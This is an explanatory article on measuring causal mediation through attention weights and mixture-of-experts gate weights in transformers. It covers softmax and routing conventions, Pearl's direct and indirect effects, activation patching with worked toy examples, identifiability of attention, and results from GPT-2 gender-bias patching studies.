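# Causal attribution through attention weights and expert routing weights in transformers

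## How attention and routing weights are computed, and what a mediator is

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Vaswani and colleagues introduced it in 2017, and most current language models are transformers. Much of a transformer's computation consists of weighted sums of vectors, with new weights computed for each input. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. In mixture-of-experts models, gate weights determine which sub-networks run and how much each one contributes.

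Attention and routing weights are numbers, one per token or one per expert, that look like shares of responsibility for a model's output. Causal attribution requires more than reading them that way. It requires working out how much of the change in the output would pass through the weights if the input were different. Statisticians call a variable in this position a mediator, and they have several definitions of the effect that passes through one. Whether those definitions suit attention and routing weights depends on how a model computes the weights.

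### Attention

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it instead of replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream. Because layers only add to the stream, information that enters it early can bypass any later component.

A transformer moves information from one token to another in its attention blocks. Each block contains several heads that work in parallel. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model still widely used in interpretability research, has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, or 144 in all.

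Take one head and one token position. From the current token's vector the head computes a query vector q. From every token so far, the current one included, it computes a key vector k and a value vector v. All three come from multiplying the token's vector by matrices that the model learned in training. The head then compares the query with each key:

sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

This number is the attention score of token j. The dot product is large when query and key point in similar directions, and dividing by the square root of the key's length d keeps the scores in a moderate range. Next, the softmax function turns the scores into shares:

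aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Suppose there are three tokens, with scores 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Their exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1, which add up to 10, so the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Adding the same constant to all three scores would leave the shares as they were, since only differences between scores matter. Each share is an attention weight, and all the shares for one query form an attention row. (Some authors use "attention score" for the share. Here a score is always the number before the softmax.)

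The last step is the weighted sum:

o = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

The head multiplies o by one more learned matrix and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. Queries and keys affect the output only through the attention weights, while the value vectors carry the content that those weights mix.

Mathematically, the softmax never gives a finite score a weight of exactly zero, because an exponential is always positive. Exact zeros come from masking. A model that predicts the next word must not use later tokens, so it sets their scores to minus infinity, and the softmax gives them a weight of zero.

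### Mixture-of-experts layers

After attention, each token's vector goes through a feed-forward network, separately from the other tokens. In an ordinary, "dense" model, every token uses the same network. A mixture-of-experts layer has several such networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) explains that this lets a model store far more parameters without a matching rise in computation per token. For example, if a layer has 128 experts and each token uses four, each token uses about 3% of the experts. Some models also have a shared expert, which every token uses regardless of the router's output.

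The router is a small learned component that produces one number per expert from the token's vector. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives the general recipe. The layer converts the router's numbers into router scores, either with a softmax across all the experts or with a sigmoid, a function that squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1 without regard to the others. Top-k selection keeps the k experts with the highest scores. Each selected expert processes the token, and the layer multiplies each expert's output by a gate weight and adds up the results:

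y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + gₙEₙ(x), with gᵢ = 0 for every expert outside the top k

The formula has the same form as the one for attention, with expert outputs in place of value vectors. But an attention head computes the value vector of every token it can attend to, however small the weight, while a mixture-of-experts layer saves computation by not computing Eᵢ(x) when gᵢ is zero.

Models differ in how they convert router scores into gate weights. Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, give an example with four experts, of which the two with the highest scores run. The router's softmax gives scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Some models use 0.4 and 0.3 directly as gate weights, for a total of 0.7. Others rescale them to sum to one, which gives 0.571 and 0.429. In both cases, the third expert gets a gate weight of zero despite its router score of 0.2.

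The table combines figures for five openly available models from Ali and colleagues, Tao and colleagues, and Engmann, Adriano and Giese's *From Observation to Intervention* (2026).

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Experts per token (k) | Router function | Sum of the k gate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | softmax | below 1, varies by token |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | softmax | below 1, varies by token |
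| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 | 4 | softmax | below 1, varies by token |
| Granite-3.0-3B | 40 | 8 | softmax | 1 |
| Moonlight | 64 | 6 | sigmoid | 2.446 |

Moonlight's gate weights sum to 2.446 because the model rescales them to sum to one and then multiplies them all by that constant. Tao and colleagues list other models that do the same, including the released code of DeepSeek-V3, where the constant is 2.5, and their own Olmo design, where it is k. For attribution, a fixed total of 2.446 is as restrictive as a fixed total of one. Moonlight also adds a learned bias to the scores when it ranks the experts but leaves the bias out of the gate weights, so the score used to select an expert is not exactly the weight that scales its output.

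The weights also sum to one if the router selects experts first and then applies the softmax only to their scores, as in Mixtral, an early open mixture-of-experts model. This gives the same weights as applying a softmax over all experts, selecting, and rescaling, because the two softmaxes differ only in their denominators and rescaling cancels that difference. *Scaling Fine-Grained MoE Beyond 50B Parameters* (2025) compares the two orders without rescaling. With standard experts, the order made little difference to the loss. With many small experts, softmax after selection did clearly better, possibly because a fixed sum keeps the size of the layer's output steadier. When k is one, softmax after selection fails because the softmax of a single number is always 1, which leaves training with no signal to improve the router.

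OLMoE's convention does not reflect a finding like that. When a user, sohampnow, asked on the model's page why the gate weights do not sum to one (*Reason for norm_topk_prob=false?*), the reply was that the team had not tested the choice and had used the default of MegaBlocks, its software library. Whether gate weights have a fixed sum therefore needs to be checked for each model.

### Mediators and their effects

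*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013, originally from 2001) gives the standard illustration of mediation. A drug treats a disease but gives some patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. The aspirin may also act on the disease, or strengthen or weaken the drug's effect. The drug can therefore affect the disease both directly and through aspirin intake, which is the mediator.

The total effect of the drug is the difference in outcome between taking it and not taking it, when patients take aspirin as they normally would. The direct effect is the same difference, but with each patient's aspirin intake held at what it would have been without the drug. A manufacturer planning to remove the headache side effect would want to know the direct effect, because it measures how well the drug would work once it no longer led people to take aspirin.

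The indirect effect is harder to isolate. Holding aspirin constant blocks the route through aspirin, but no variable can be held constant to block the direct route. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give the patient as much aspirin as they would have taken while on the drug. Any change in the outcome must then be due to the aspirin the drug would have led them to take.

In symbols, let x₀ be the original condition and x₁ the changed one. M(x) is the value that the mediator takes by itself under x, and Y(x, m) is the output with input x and the mediator set to m. Four differences matter:

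| Name | Formula |
|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(x₁, M(x₁)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀)) |
| Direct effect | Y(x₁, M(x₀)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀)) |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(x₀, M(x₁)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀)) |
| Total indirect effect | Y(x₁, M(x₁)) − Y(x₁, M(x₀)) |

Both indirect effects measure what happens when the mediator moves from M(x₀) to M(x₁). For the pure indirect effect, everything else stays in the original condition, x₀. For the total indirect effect, everything else has already changed to x₁. The direct effect and the total indirect effect always add up to the total effect because their Y(x₁, M(x₀)) terms cancel. The direct effect and the pure indirect effect may not add up to the total effect.

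An example from Pearl shows how much the pure and total indirect effects can differ. A patient takes aspirin only when on a drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. We also assume that aspirin alone does nothing, and we score recovery as 1 and no recovery as 0. With the drug, the patient takes aspirin and recovers; without it, neither happens, so the total effect is 1. The direct effect is 0 because the drug doesn't work without aspirin. The pure indirect effect is also 0 because aspirin does nothing without the drug. The total indirect effect is 1 because a patient already on the drug would not recover if the aspirin were taken away.

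This subtlety can cause confusion because papers name the effects differently, so the natural indirect effect for Pearl's patient is 0 or 1 depending on the author. According to *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015), Robins and Greenland defined "pure" direct and indirect effects in 1992, and Pearl renamed them "natural" in 2001. But the same paper uses "natural indirect effect" for the other indirect effect, the one with the exposure at its active value. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) uses the name for both and distinguishes them with a subscript, while *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls them the "pure natural" and "total natural" indirect effects.

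The confusion has carried over into research on language models. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) follows Pearl and uses "natural indirect effect" for the pure indirect effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) follows the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele and uses the same term for the total indirect effect, acknowledging the clash in a footnote. It is safest to drop "natural" and speak of pure and total indirect effects, terms that also appear in *Causation, mediation and explanation*, a review of VanderWeele's book on the subject. "Direct effect" without an adjective will mean the one in the table, which the same literature calls the pure direct effect.

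### From patients to models

Of the quantities in the table, an ordinary experiment on patients can measure only the total effect. The other three each combine one treatment condition with the aspirin intake from the other. Finding out how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken on the drug requires treating that patient, who is then no longer untreated. Statisticians instead rely on assumptions about groups of people, and those assumptions are often hard to defend.

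Vig and colleagues point out that one can run the same neural network on the same input under any intervention and read off the result. They treat internal components as mediators, meaning that the input influences a neuron or an attention head, which in turn influences the output. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), extends the idea to any intermediate quantity in the network's computation, from a single neuron to a whole layer.

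We set a mediator by patching, which means replacing an internal quantity in one run with its value from another run. Measuring the pure indirect effect takes three runs. The base run uses the original input, and we record its output. The changed run uses the altered input, and we save the mediator's value. The third run uses the original input again, but we overwrite the mediator with the saved value when the computation reaches it and let everything downstream recompute. The pure indirect effect is the third run's output minus the base run's output. For the total indirect effect, we insert the mediator's base value into the changed run and subtract the resulting output from the changed run's unpatched output.

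In an example from Vig and colleagues, the original input is the prompt "The nurse said that", and the output is the probability that GPT-2 continues with "he" divided by the probability that it continues with "she". This ratio is 3.1% / 22.4%, or about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises it to 31.5% / 2.4%, or about 13.1. The total effect is this change, which Vig and colleagues express as a proportion (13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6), whereas Pearl would subtract one ratio from the other. Patching then measures how much of the increase a particular neuron can produce by itself while the prompt still contains "nurse".

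Papers differ in the sign of the indirect effect and in the choice of base run, so both should be checked before comparing numbers across papers. The formula in Mueller and colleagues subtracts the patched output from the unpatched one, which is the reverse of the order above. For the base run, many researchers distinguish a "clean" input, which brings out the behaviour under study, from a "corrupted" one, which does not. Vaidvanathan and colleagues take the corrupted run as the base, so "denoising", which inserts a clean value into the corrupted run, measures the pure indirect effect, and "noising", which inserts a corrupted value into the clean run, measures the total indirect effect. If the clean run is the base instead, the labels swap, because the total indirect effect of going from x₀ to x₁ is the pure indirect effect of going from x₁ to x₀ with its sign flipped. Readers therefore need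 to know which run is the base to interpret a label like "natural indirect effect".

There is also always a path from input to output that bypasses the mediator. Vaidvanathan and colleagues stress that the residual stream carries information around every component, so no attention head or expert layer is the only path. If the mediator is an attention row without the value vectors it multiplies, there is another bypass inside the head, because a new input changes the value vectors as well as the weights.

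### A running example

An example small enough to check by hand will be useful from here on. One attention head attends to three tokens, and each value vector is a single number, so the head's output is also a single number. We treat this output as the output of the whole model. The mediator is the attention row.

| | Attention weights | Values | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1, 4, 10 | 0.6 + 1.2 + 1.0 = 2.8 |
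| Changed run | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1, 2, 6 | 0.2 + 0.6 + 3.0 = 3.8 |

The base weights are the ones that came out of the softmax earlier. If m is a row of three weights and v(x) the list of values that the head computes from input x, then

Y(x, m) = m₁v₁(x) + m₂v₂(x) + m₃v₃(x)

The input affects the output through both the row of attention weights and the values. The same numbers can also be read as the rescaled gate weights of three selected experts in a mixture-of-experts layer, where the experts' outputs replace the values.

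Treating these weights as mediators raises two problems that aspirin doesn't. First, attention weights always sum to one, and the gate weights of the selected experts often have a fixed total too, so changing one weight means changing at least one other. Second, many weights are exactly zero, especially those of experts the router doesn't select, which produce no output for a weight to multiply.

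## Separating a weight from the vector it multiplies

An attention weight acts only through the value vector it multiplies, and changing the input usually changes both. Before attributing an effect to the weights, we need to check that they qualify as a mediator and then find a way to change them without changing the values.

### Conditions for a mediator

A quantity mediates the effect of an input change if it depends on the input, it affects the output, and we can set it without changing anything the model computes before it or alongside it. Whatever the model computes after the mediator has to be free to change with the new value, or there would be no effect to measure.

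An attention row meets all three conditions. It depends on the input through the queries and keys, and it affects the output through the weighted sum. Because the head computes its value vectors with a separate matrix, a researcher can overwrite the row after the softmax without changing any value vector.

A token's gate vector, the list of its gate weights, also qualifies. The router computes it from the token's vector, and it scales the experts' outputs. If a replacement gate vector gives weight to an expert that the router had not selected, the program must also run that expert. The result is still well defined because an expert's output depends only on the token's vector.

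A single weight fails the third condition. If we raise the third weight in the running example from 0.1 to 0.5 and leave the others unchanged, the weights sum to 1.4, which no softmax can produce. So for now we treat the whole attention row or the whole gate vector as the mediator.

We judge whether a row depends on the input by comparing two particular inputs. Suppose a head gives 95% of its attention to the first token in both the base run and the changed run. Its row may matter a great deal to the output, but it can mediate very little of the difference between those runs. The learned bias that Moonlight adds when ranking experts is the same for every input, so it mediates none of the difference between any two runs, even though it influences which experts the model uses.

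### Running an intervention and fitting a regression

Studies of patients need further assumptions. Suppose patients with a more severe illness take more aspirin and also recover more slowly. High aspirin intake would then be correlated with slow recovery even if aspirin did nothing. Randomly assigning the drug doesn't solve this, because nobody randomly assigned the aspirin. Researchers have to assume no unmeasured confounding, meaning they have measured every common cause of the mediator and the outcome.

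Networks contain many common causes. For example, the residual stream determines the attention row and also affects the output through the values and later layers. But patching sets the row directly, regardless of what the residual stream contains. Since we can run any such patch, we don't need to assume anything about confounding.

Researchers usually report a score averaged over many prompts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats the choice of prompts and components as a population of tests, and the reported score as the average over that population. A different population can give a different average, even if every run is exact.

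Recording weights and outputs from many runs and fitting a regression to them reintroduces confounding. Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) fitted such a regression in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* and drew cautious conclusions from it. In their main experiment, they edited the matrices that produce queries and keys, deleting the 1% of directions that those matrices amplify most. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on a set of maths word problems fell from 57.8% to 32.7%. On 400 paired examples, the edit also raised the entropy of selected attention rows (a measure of how evenly they spread their weight) by 42% and lowered the attention on task-relevant tokens by 18 percentage points.

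Shihab and colleagues then regressed the outcome on whether the model had been edited. When they added the entropy and the attention on relevant tokens to the regression, the coefficient for the edit shrank by 46%. Many older studies of people would have reported this drop as "46% of the effect is mediated". Shihab and colleagues call it descriptive and give neither variable a causal percentage, because they had not randomized the two variables, which may share unmeasured causes with the outcome.

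Queries and keys affect the output only through attention weights, so an edit confined to the query and key matrices must have its entire effect through those weights. This is another reason not to read the 46% as the share that passes through them. The remaining 54% probably reflects changes in the attention rows that two summary numbers don't capture. Patching the edited model's rows into the original model would avoid this problem.

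### Weights, values and head output

Mueller and colleagues classify interpretability studies by the kind of mediator they use. A single attention head has three candidate mediators: the attention weights, the value vectors, and the head's output, which combines the two. The table shows the result of patching each one from the changed run into the base run in the running example, where the base output is 2.8.

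| Patched into the base run | Path it opens | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | input → queries and keys → weights → output | 6.4 | +3.6 |
| Values (1, 2, 6) | input → values → output | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| Head output (3.8) | both of these | 3.8 | +1.0 |

Patching the weights, as Vig and colleagues did, shows that the new row by itself would more than double the output. The new values by themselves would lower it. Someone who patched only the head's output would see a modest increase and could not tell that it came from two changes pulling in opposite directions. (The first two effects don't sum to the third because the head multiplies weights by values.)

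We can also patch in the other direction, putting the base row into the changed run. The new input can then still act through the values but not through this head's weights. In a full model, all three patches leave out the route around the head through the residual stream. In the toy example, the head is the whole model, so patching its output reproduces the total effect.

In real models, patching the attention pattern alone can give a different result from patching the vectors that the head writes. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), the pattern patch scored 0.35 on the paper's measure of recovery for one head in one prompt setting, and the vector patch scored 0.88. The vector patch also scored higher in two of the other three settings. These scores are not shares of a whole, and the paper warns against adding them. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) sorts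 its experiments by whether the effect runs through queries and keys, through values, or through both. It uses Shapley values, which average the effect of changing one pathway over the possible states of the other.

Some patches fall between the three types. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) replaces a token's key and value vectors together, but only for the positions that produce the answer. This can change how much attention the token gets and what it contributes, so it tests the whole connection between two tokens. The paper also masks the connection, which shows whether the answer depends on it but not what information it carries.

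An experiment can also patch only one of the causes of the weights. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of a model that processes images and text, patches queries and keys separately. In that model, four heads share each set of keys, so overwriting the keys would disturb all four heads. The experimenters instead recompute the scores of just one head with the new keys, which leaves the other three heads as they were, as the third condition for a mediator requires.

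### Different weights with the same output

We often can't work out the attention weights from the value vectors and the head's output. In the base run, the row (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the values 1, 4 and 10 give 2.8. But the row (0.8, 0, 0.2) also gives 0.8 + 0 + 2.0 = 2.8, and so does (0.4, 0.6, 0). The second token's weight can therefore be zero or the largest of the three without changing the number the rest of the model receives.

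Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that long inputs normally allow different attention weights to produce the same head output. If each value vector has d numbers, the output gives d equations that the weights must satisfy, and the requirement that they sum to one adds another. With n tokens there are n unknown weights, so the row of weights can move in at least n − d − 1 independent directions without changing the output. The weights also can't be negative, but the softmax makes every unmasked weight positive, so a small move in any of these directions is possible. If one token has nearly all the attention, the move can only be tiny.

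If the number of tokens exceeds the value dimension by more than one, infinitely many rows of attention weights give the same output. The value dimension is 64 in BERT, the 2018 Google model that Brunner and colleagues studied. Current models often have value dimensions of around 100 and read thousands of tokens, so they easily meet this condition.

Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention", which removes the part of the attention row that has no influence on the output. In BERT it was identical to ordinary attention for sequences shorter than 64 tokens, and the two became less correlated as sequences grew longer. Earlier work had found that BERT's middle layers attend heavily to the separator token that marks the end of a sentence, but effective attention showed no such peak.

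But effective attention depends on the values as well as the weights. In our example it is about (0.02, 0.10, 0.24), which is proportional to the values 1, 4 and 10. The first token has 60% of the actual attention but the smallest effective attention, because its value is small. The effective weights also don't sum to one, and in other cases some are negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant whose weights are nonnegative and sum to one. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) instead changes the model, choosing the dimension of the value vectors based on the length of text for which the weights should be unique.

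This result doesn't rule out causal attribution, because we can read the row directly from the model instead of inferring it from the output, and patching in a particular row has one definite effect. But a zero effect doesn't show that the row stayed the same. Two rows that give the same output in one run can also give different outputs in another. With the changed run's values of 1, 2 and 6, the row (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) gives 1.8, while (0.8, 0, 0.2) gives 2.0.

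### What causes an attention score

Patching a row shows what the weights do, but not why the head produced them. Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace how a model's internal features influence one another, originally didn't explain this either. A feature is a direction in the model's vectors that tends to correspond to a recognizable concept. The researchers treated the attention weights as fixed to keep the influences between features linear. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain that for many prompts this left out the crux of the computation.

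Their solution relies on the score being a dot product. If the query token's vector is a sum of features and so is the key token's, the score is a sum over pairs of features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes this as

s = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ zⱼ sᵢⱼ + bias terms

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i at the query token, zⱼ is the strength of feature j at the key token, and sᵢⱼ is the score that the two features would produce at unit strength. In practice there is also an error term, because features never reconstruct a vector perfectly. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds its features by a different method and reports how much of the score they leave unexplained.

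In an example from Kamath and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads a text that mentions Aunt Sally and predicts "Sally" after a second "Aunt". The old graph showed only that the model attended to "Sally". The new method found that the heads involved responded to features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the "Sally" token, but only where those heads computed their attention scores. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". Because the value vectors were unchanged at that step, the experiment tests a cause of the weights separately from the vectors they multiply.

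Another test had a model answer whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour fitted, and others when it didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries shifted their attention and changed the answer from yes to no.

The method explains scores, but each weight also depends on the other scores in its row. A feature that adds one to every score in a row would appear as a large contributor but change none of the weights. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that they have to look for the effects of this competition between tokens by hand.

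Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, address part of this problem. They split each score by the earlier head or layer that contributed to it and rank contributors by how much their contributions vary across tokens, so a contribution that is the same for every token counts as zero. They tested the method on GPT-2 small with sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the answer is "Alice". Earlier patching work had found that some heads detect the repeated name, and that separate "S-inhibition" heads steer the answer-copying heads away from that name by changing their queries. Chen and colleagues recovered the connection from the S-inhibition heads to the copying heads in all 300 tracings, without patching.

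When Chen and colleagues traced credit through queries, keys and values, "Alice" received more credit than any other token except the first in 98% of the prompts. When they traced it through keys alone, this happened in 58%. But their method assigns a third of the credit to each of the three routes by convention, so it can't measure how much of an effect passes through weights rather than values. They also note that the method describes what the model computed on a given input, not what it would compute if something changed.

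### Attention as a causal graph of the input

Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023) argue in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* that attention weights encode causal relations among the input tokens themselves, such as one purchase in a customer's history leading to another. The causal relations discussed so far were inside the model, where an input changes a weight and the weight changes the output.

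Rohekar and colleagues start from a linear causal model in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus random noise. Solving the model's equations gives a matrix of total effects, which multiplies the noise to produce the variables. An attention head has a similar form, with the attention matrix A multiplying the values to produce the outputs. If the values of different tokens are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the covariance of the outputs is AAᵀ. They match this to the covariance that the causal model implies, and so read A as the matrix of total effects. They then use the correlations in AAᵀ to search for causal graphs, using only the deepest attention layer and treating the earlier ones as context.

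Their theorem states that the true graph is among those the method finds. It assumes that a causal model of this general kind generated every training sequence and that each output vector uniquely represents its token. The derivation also needs the values to be uncorrelated, which seems unlikely in ordinary text, where words repeat and related words occur together. The matching covariance makes A a candidate for the matrix of total effects but doesn't establish that it is that matrix, because multiplying A on the right by any rotation leaves AAᵀ unchanged.

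Patching a row of attention weights can show that a recommendation depends on the attention paid to an earlier purchase, but it doesn't test whether that purchase caused the customer to make a later one.

### Stating causal assumptions

Two position papers from 2026 argue that interpretability researchers should state their causal claims much more precisely. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to specify the quantity they want to measure, the interventions that would measure it, and the alternative explanations that the evidence can't rule out. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. In one common case, a patching experiment shows that a component is sufficient to change a behaviour, and researchers then describe the component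 as *the* mechanism, even though other components might also be sufficient.

Joshi and colleagues also write that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable. These are claims about what a model would have done on the same prompt under an intervention nobody ran. This seems too pessimistic for attention rows, where one can usually run the intervention. Their worry is more justified for concepts such as honesty, because nobody knows exactly which internal quantity to set. It also applies to any claim that a result will hold on new prompts. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) cites their warning and uses patches whose predicted answer differs from that of both original runs, so a prediction is less likely to be correct by accident.

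The main opposing view is that a method is good if it helps with a useful task, whether or not it identifies a true cause. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task predicts success on other tasks only if the method has found something that holds beyond the first.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want papers to list their assumptions in numbered form, test at least one, and explain what would follow if the assumptions failed. None of the ten papers they picked had a dedicated section for this, although six discussed some assumptions. They also found no such section in a larger audit of 30 papers, but the coders saw only abstracts and basic details, which would rarely reveal one. The audit is therefore weaker evidence of a widespread gap than "0 out of 30" suggests. Lin and Liu respond to the objection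 that such lists would become boilerplate by saying that reviewers should check whether the assumptions have substance.

One assumption behind patching is that a patch doesn't activate parallel circuits that were previously dormant. The Aunt Sally experiment shows why this matters for attention weights. Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get their effect, and they suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a later head starts attending to it. When they froze the attention of the heads they weren't altering, they could get the same effect by altering fewer than half as many heads. The measured effect of a head's weights therefore depends on whether the attention of later heads can change in response.

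## Measuring indirect effects by swapping attention weights between runs

In 2020, Vig and colleagues measured indirect effects for attention weights by taking the weights a head computed for one sentence and inserting them while the model processed another. Later experiments applied this basic design to images, sets of heads, and models so large that researchers estimate most effects instead of measuring them.

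### The procedure

The attention experiments use sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits better if "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" fits better if "she" is the farmer. The output is the probability of "was screaming" divided by the probability of "was caring". Each continuation has two words, so Vig and colleagues take the geometric mean of the word probabilities. If the model associates nurses with women, changing "she" to "he" should raise this ratio, because "he" then points to the farmer.

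For one head, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the sentence ending in "she" and record the ratio. This is the base run.
2. Run the model on the sentence ending in "he" and save the head's attention weights. This is the changed run.
3. Run the "she" sentence again, but overwrite the head's attention weights with the saved ones. The head applies them to the value vectors of the "she" sentence, and all later layers recompute as usual.
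4. Divide the new ratio by the base ratio and subtract one.

The result is the head's pure indirect effect as a proportion, so 0.1 means that the new weights alone raised the ratio by 10%. For the direct effect, Vig and colleagues ran the "he" sentence with the head's weights from the "she" sentence. They repeated this for every head and sentence, then averaged over sentences. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so step 3 takes 144 runs per sentence.

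Because we recompute the later layers, the swap may also change the attention weights of later heads, as probably happened in the Aunt Sally experiment. In step 3, we count any such change as part of the first head's effect. If we overwrite the attention weights of all heads at once, none of them can change in response.

Vig and colleagues also kept only sentences whose prompt ends in the pronoun. A token in GPT-2 can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so every token before the pronoun has the same vectors in both runs, at every layer. Each head's attention weights therefore differ between the runs only in the pronoun's row. The value vectors that this row multiplies are also the same, apart from the pronoun's own. This design makes it easier to separate weights from values, and many later experiments don't have it.

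### Why whole rows, and why the prompts must line up

Swapping a single weight, such as the one from "she" to "nurse", would usually leave a row that no longer sums to one. Replacing the whole row with the one from the changed run avoids this, and the new row is one the head has actually produced.

Another reason, according to Vig and colleagues, is that heads often attend to a word next to the relevant one. Of the three heads with the largest effects in GPT-2 small, one attends to the person who fits the stereotype, another to the words just after that person, and the third to the other person. Swapping only the weights on "nurse" and "farmer" would miss much of what the second of these heads does.

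Swapping rows requires the two prompts to line up token by token, because a row lists weights in order of position. If the changed sentence began "The old nurse", its row would have one weight too many for the base sentence, and the weight for "old" would fall on "nurse". Replacing "she" with "he" avoids this because each is a single token. For the same reason, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, chose single-token place names when they changed "Barcelona" to "Beijing" in a prompt about a city's country.

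Alignment also provides a check on the patching code. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that replacing the vectors at every position of one layer gives exactly the total effect if the prompts have the same length and their positions correspond. Code that fails to reproduce the changed run's output in this case has a bug. Patching only some positions isn't guaranteed to give the total effect. In one of their examples, two film reviews differ in an adjective and a verb, and patching either word alone at an early layer moves the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer.

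### Results for GPT-2

Vig and colleagues used sentences from two datasets, Winobias and Winogender. Winobias pairs two occupations with opposite gender stereotypes, as in the nurse and farmer sentence, and 160 sentences in its development set fitted their format. Winogender pairs an occupation with another participant, and 44 sentences fitted. The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio when the pronoun changes without any patching.

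| Model | Parameters | Heads | Winobias, selected sentences | Winobias, all 160 | Winogender, selected sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 82 million | 72 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 144 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 384 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 720 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 1,200 | 1.05 | 0.66 | 0.34 |

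In GPT-2 XL, changing the pronoun roughly doubled the ratio on the selected sentences. GPT-2 small with random weights showed an effect of only 0.07 on Winobias, so the effect mostly comes from training. Larger models generally showed larger effects, though not with every increase in size.

For the "selected" columns, Vig and colleagues removed every sentence with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive one. They reported most of their results on the remaining sentences. This filtering makes sense for a study of mediation, since a sentence with no total effect has little to mediate. But it roughly doubles the apparent bias of GPT-2 small, and DistilGPT-2 shows almost no bias on the full set.

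In every model except DistilGPT-2, most of the total effect went through the attention weights. When Vig and colleagues swapped the weights of all heads together, the indirect effect in these models was larger than the direct effect. The rest of the effect went through other paths, since the word "he" can also influence the continuation through its own vector in the residual stream.

A few heads in the middle layers had much larger effects than the others. To find out how many heads it takes to reproduce the effect of swapping all of them, Vig and colleagues built up a set greedily, adding whichever head raised the effect most at each step. In GPT-2 small, 10 of the 144 heads were enough, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so a well-chosen few could match the total without them.

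Vig and colleagues also added up the effects of swapping each head separately and compared the sum with the effect of swapping all heads together. Across the GPT-2 models, the two differed by 0.7% to 11.3% of the joint effect. They took this as a sign that the heads work largely independently, although the architecture doesn't guarantee that the separate effects will add up to the joint effect.

The indirect effects were also concentrated in a few heads in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predict text from left to right. The evidence from BERT-style models, which fill in missing words, is weaker. These models have no single obvious way to score a continuation of several words, and in BERT-large the effects looked concentrated under one scoring method and spread out under another.

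### Swapping attention within one run

The two attention rows can also come from different moments in the same answer. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) made this kind of swap in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*. They studied Molmo-7B, a model that processes images and text and counts objects by "pointing", which means writing down each object's coordinates before giving the total. Nobody had trained its attention to follow the objects, so the researchers wanted to know whether it did and whether the coordinates depended on it.

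The researchers first compared the centre of the attention over the image with the coordinates that the model wrote, and found the closest match in layer 19. Then they picked two objects from the same answer, A and B, and replaced the attention map for A with the map for B while the model was writing A's coordinates. Both maps cover the same image, so their positions already line up. The score measures how much more likely the swap made B's coordinates, and it also peaked sharply in layer 19.

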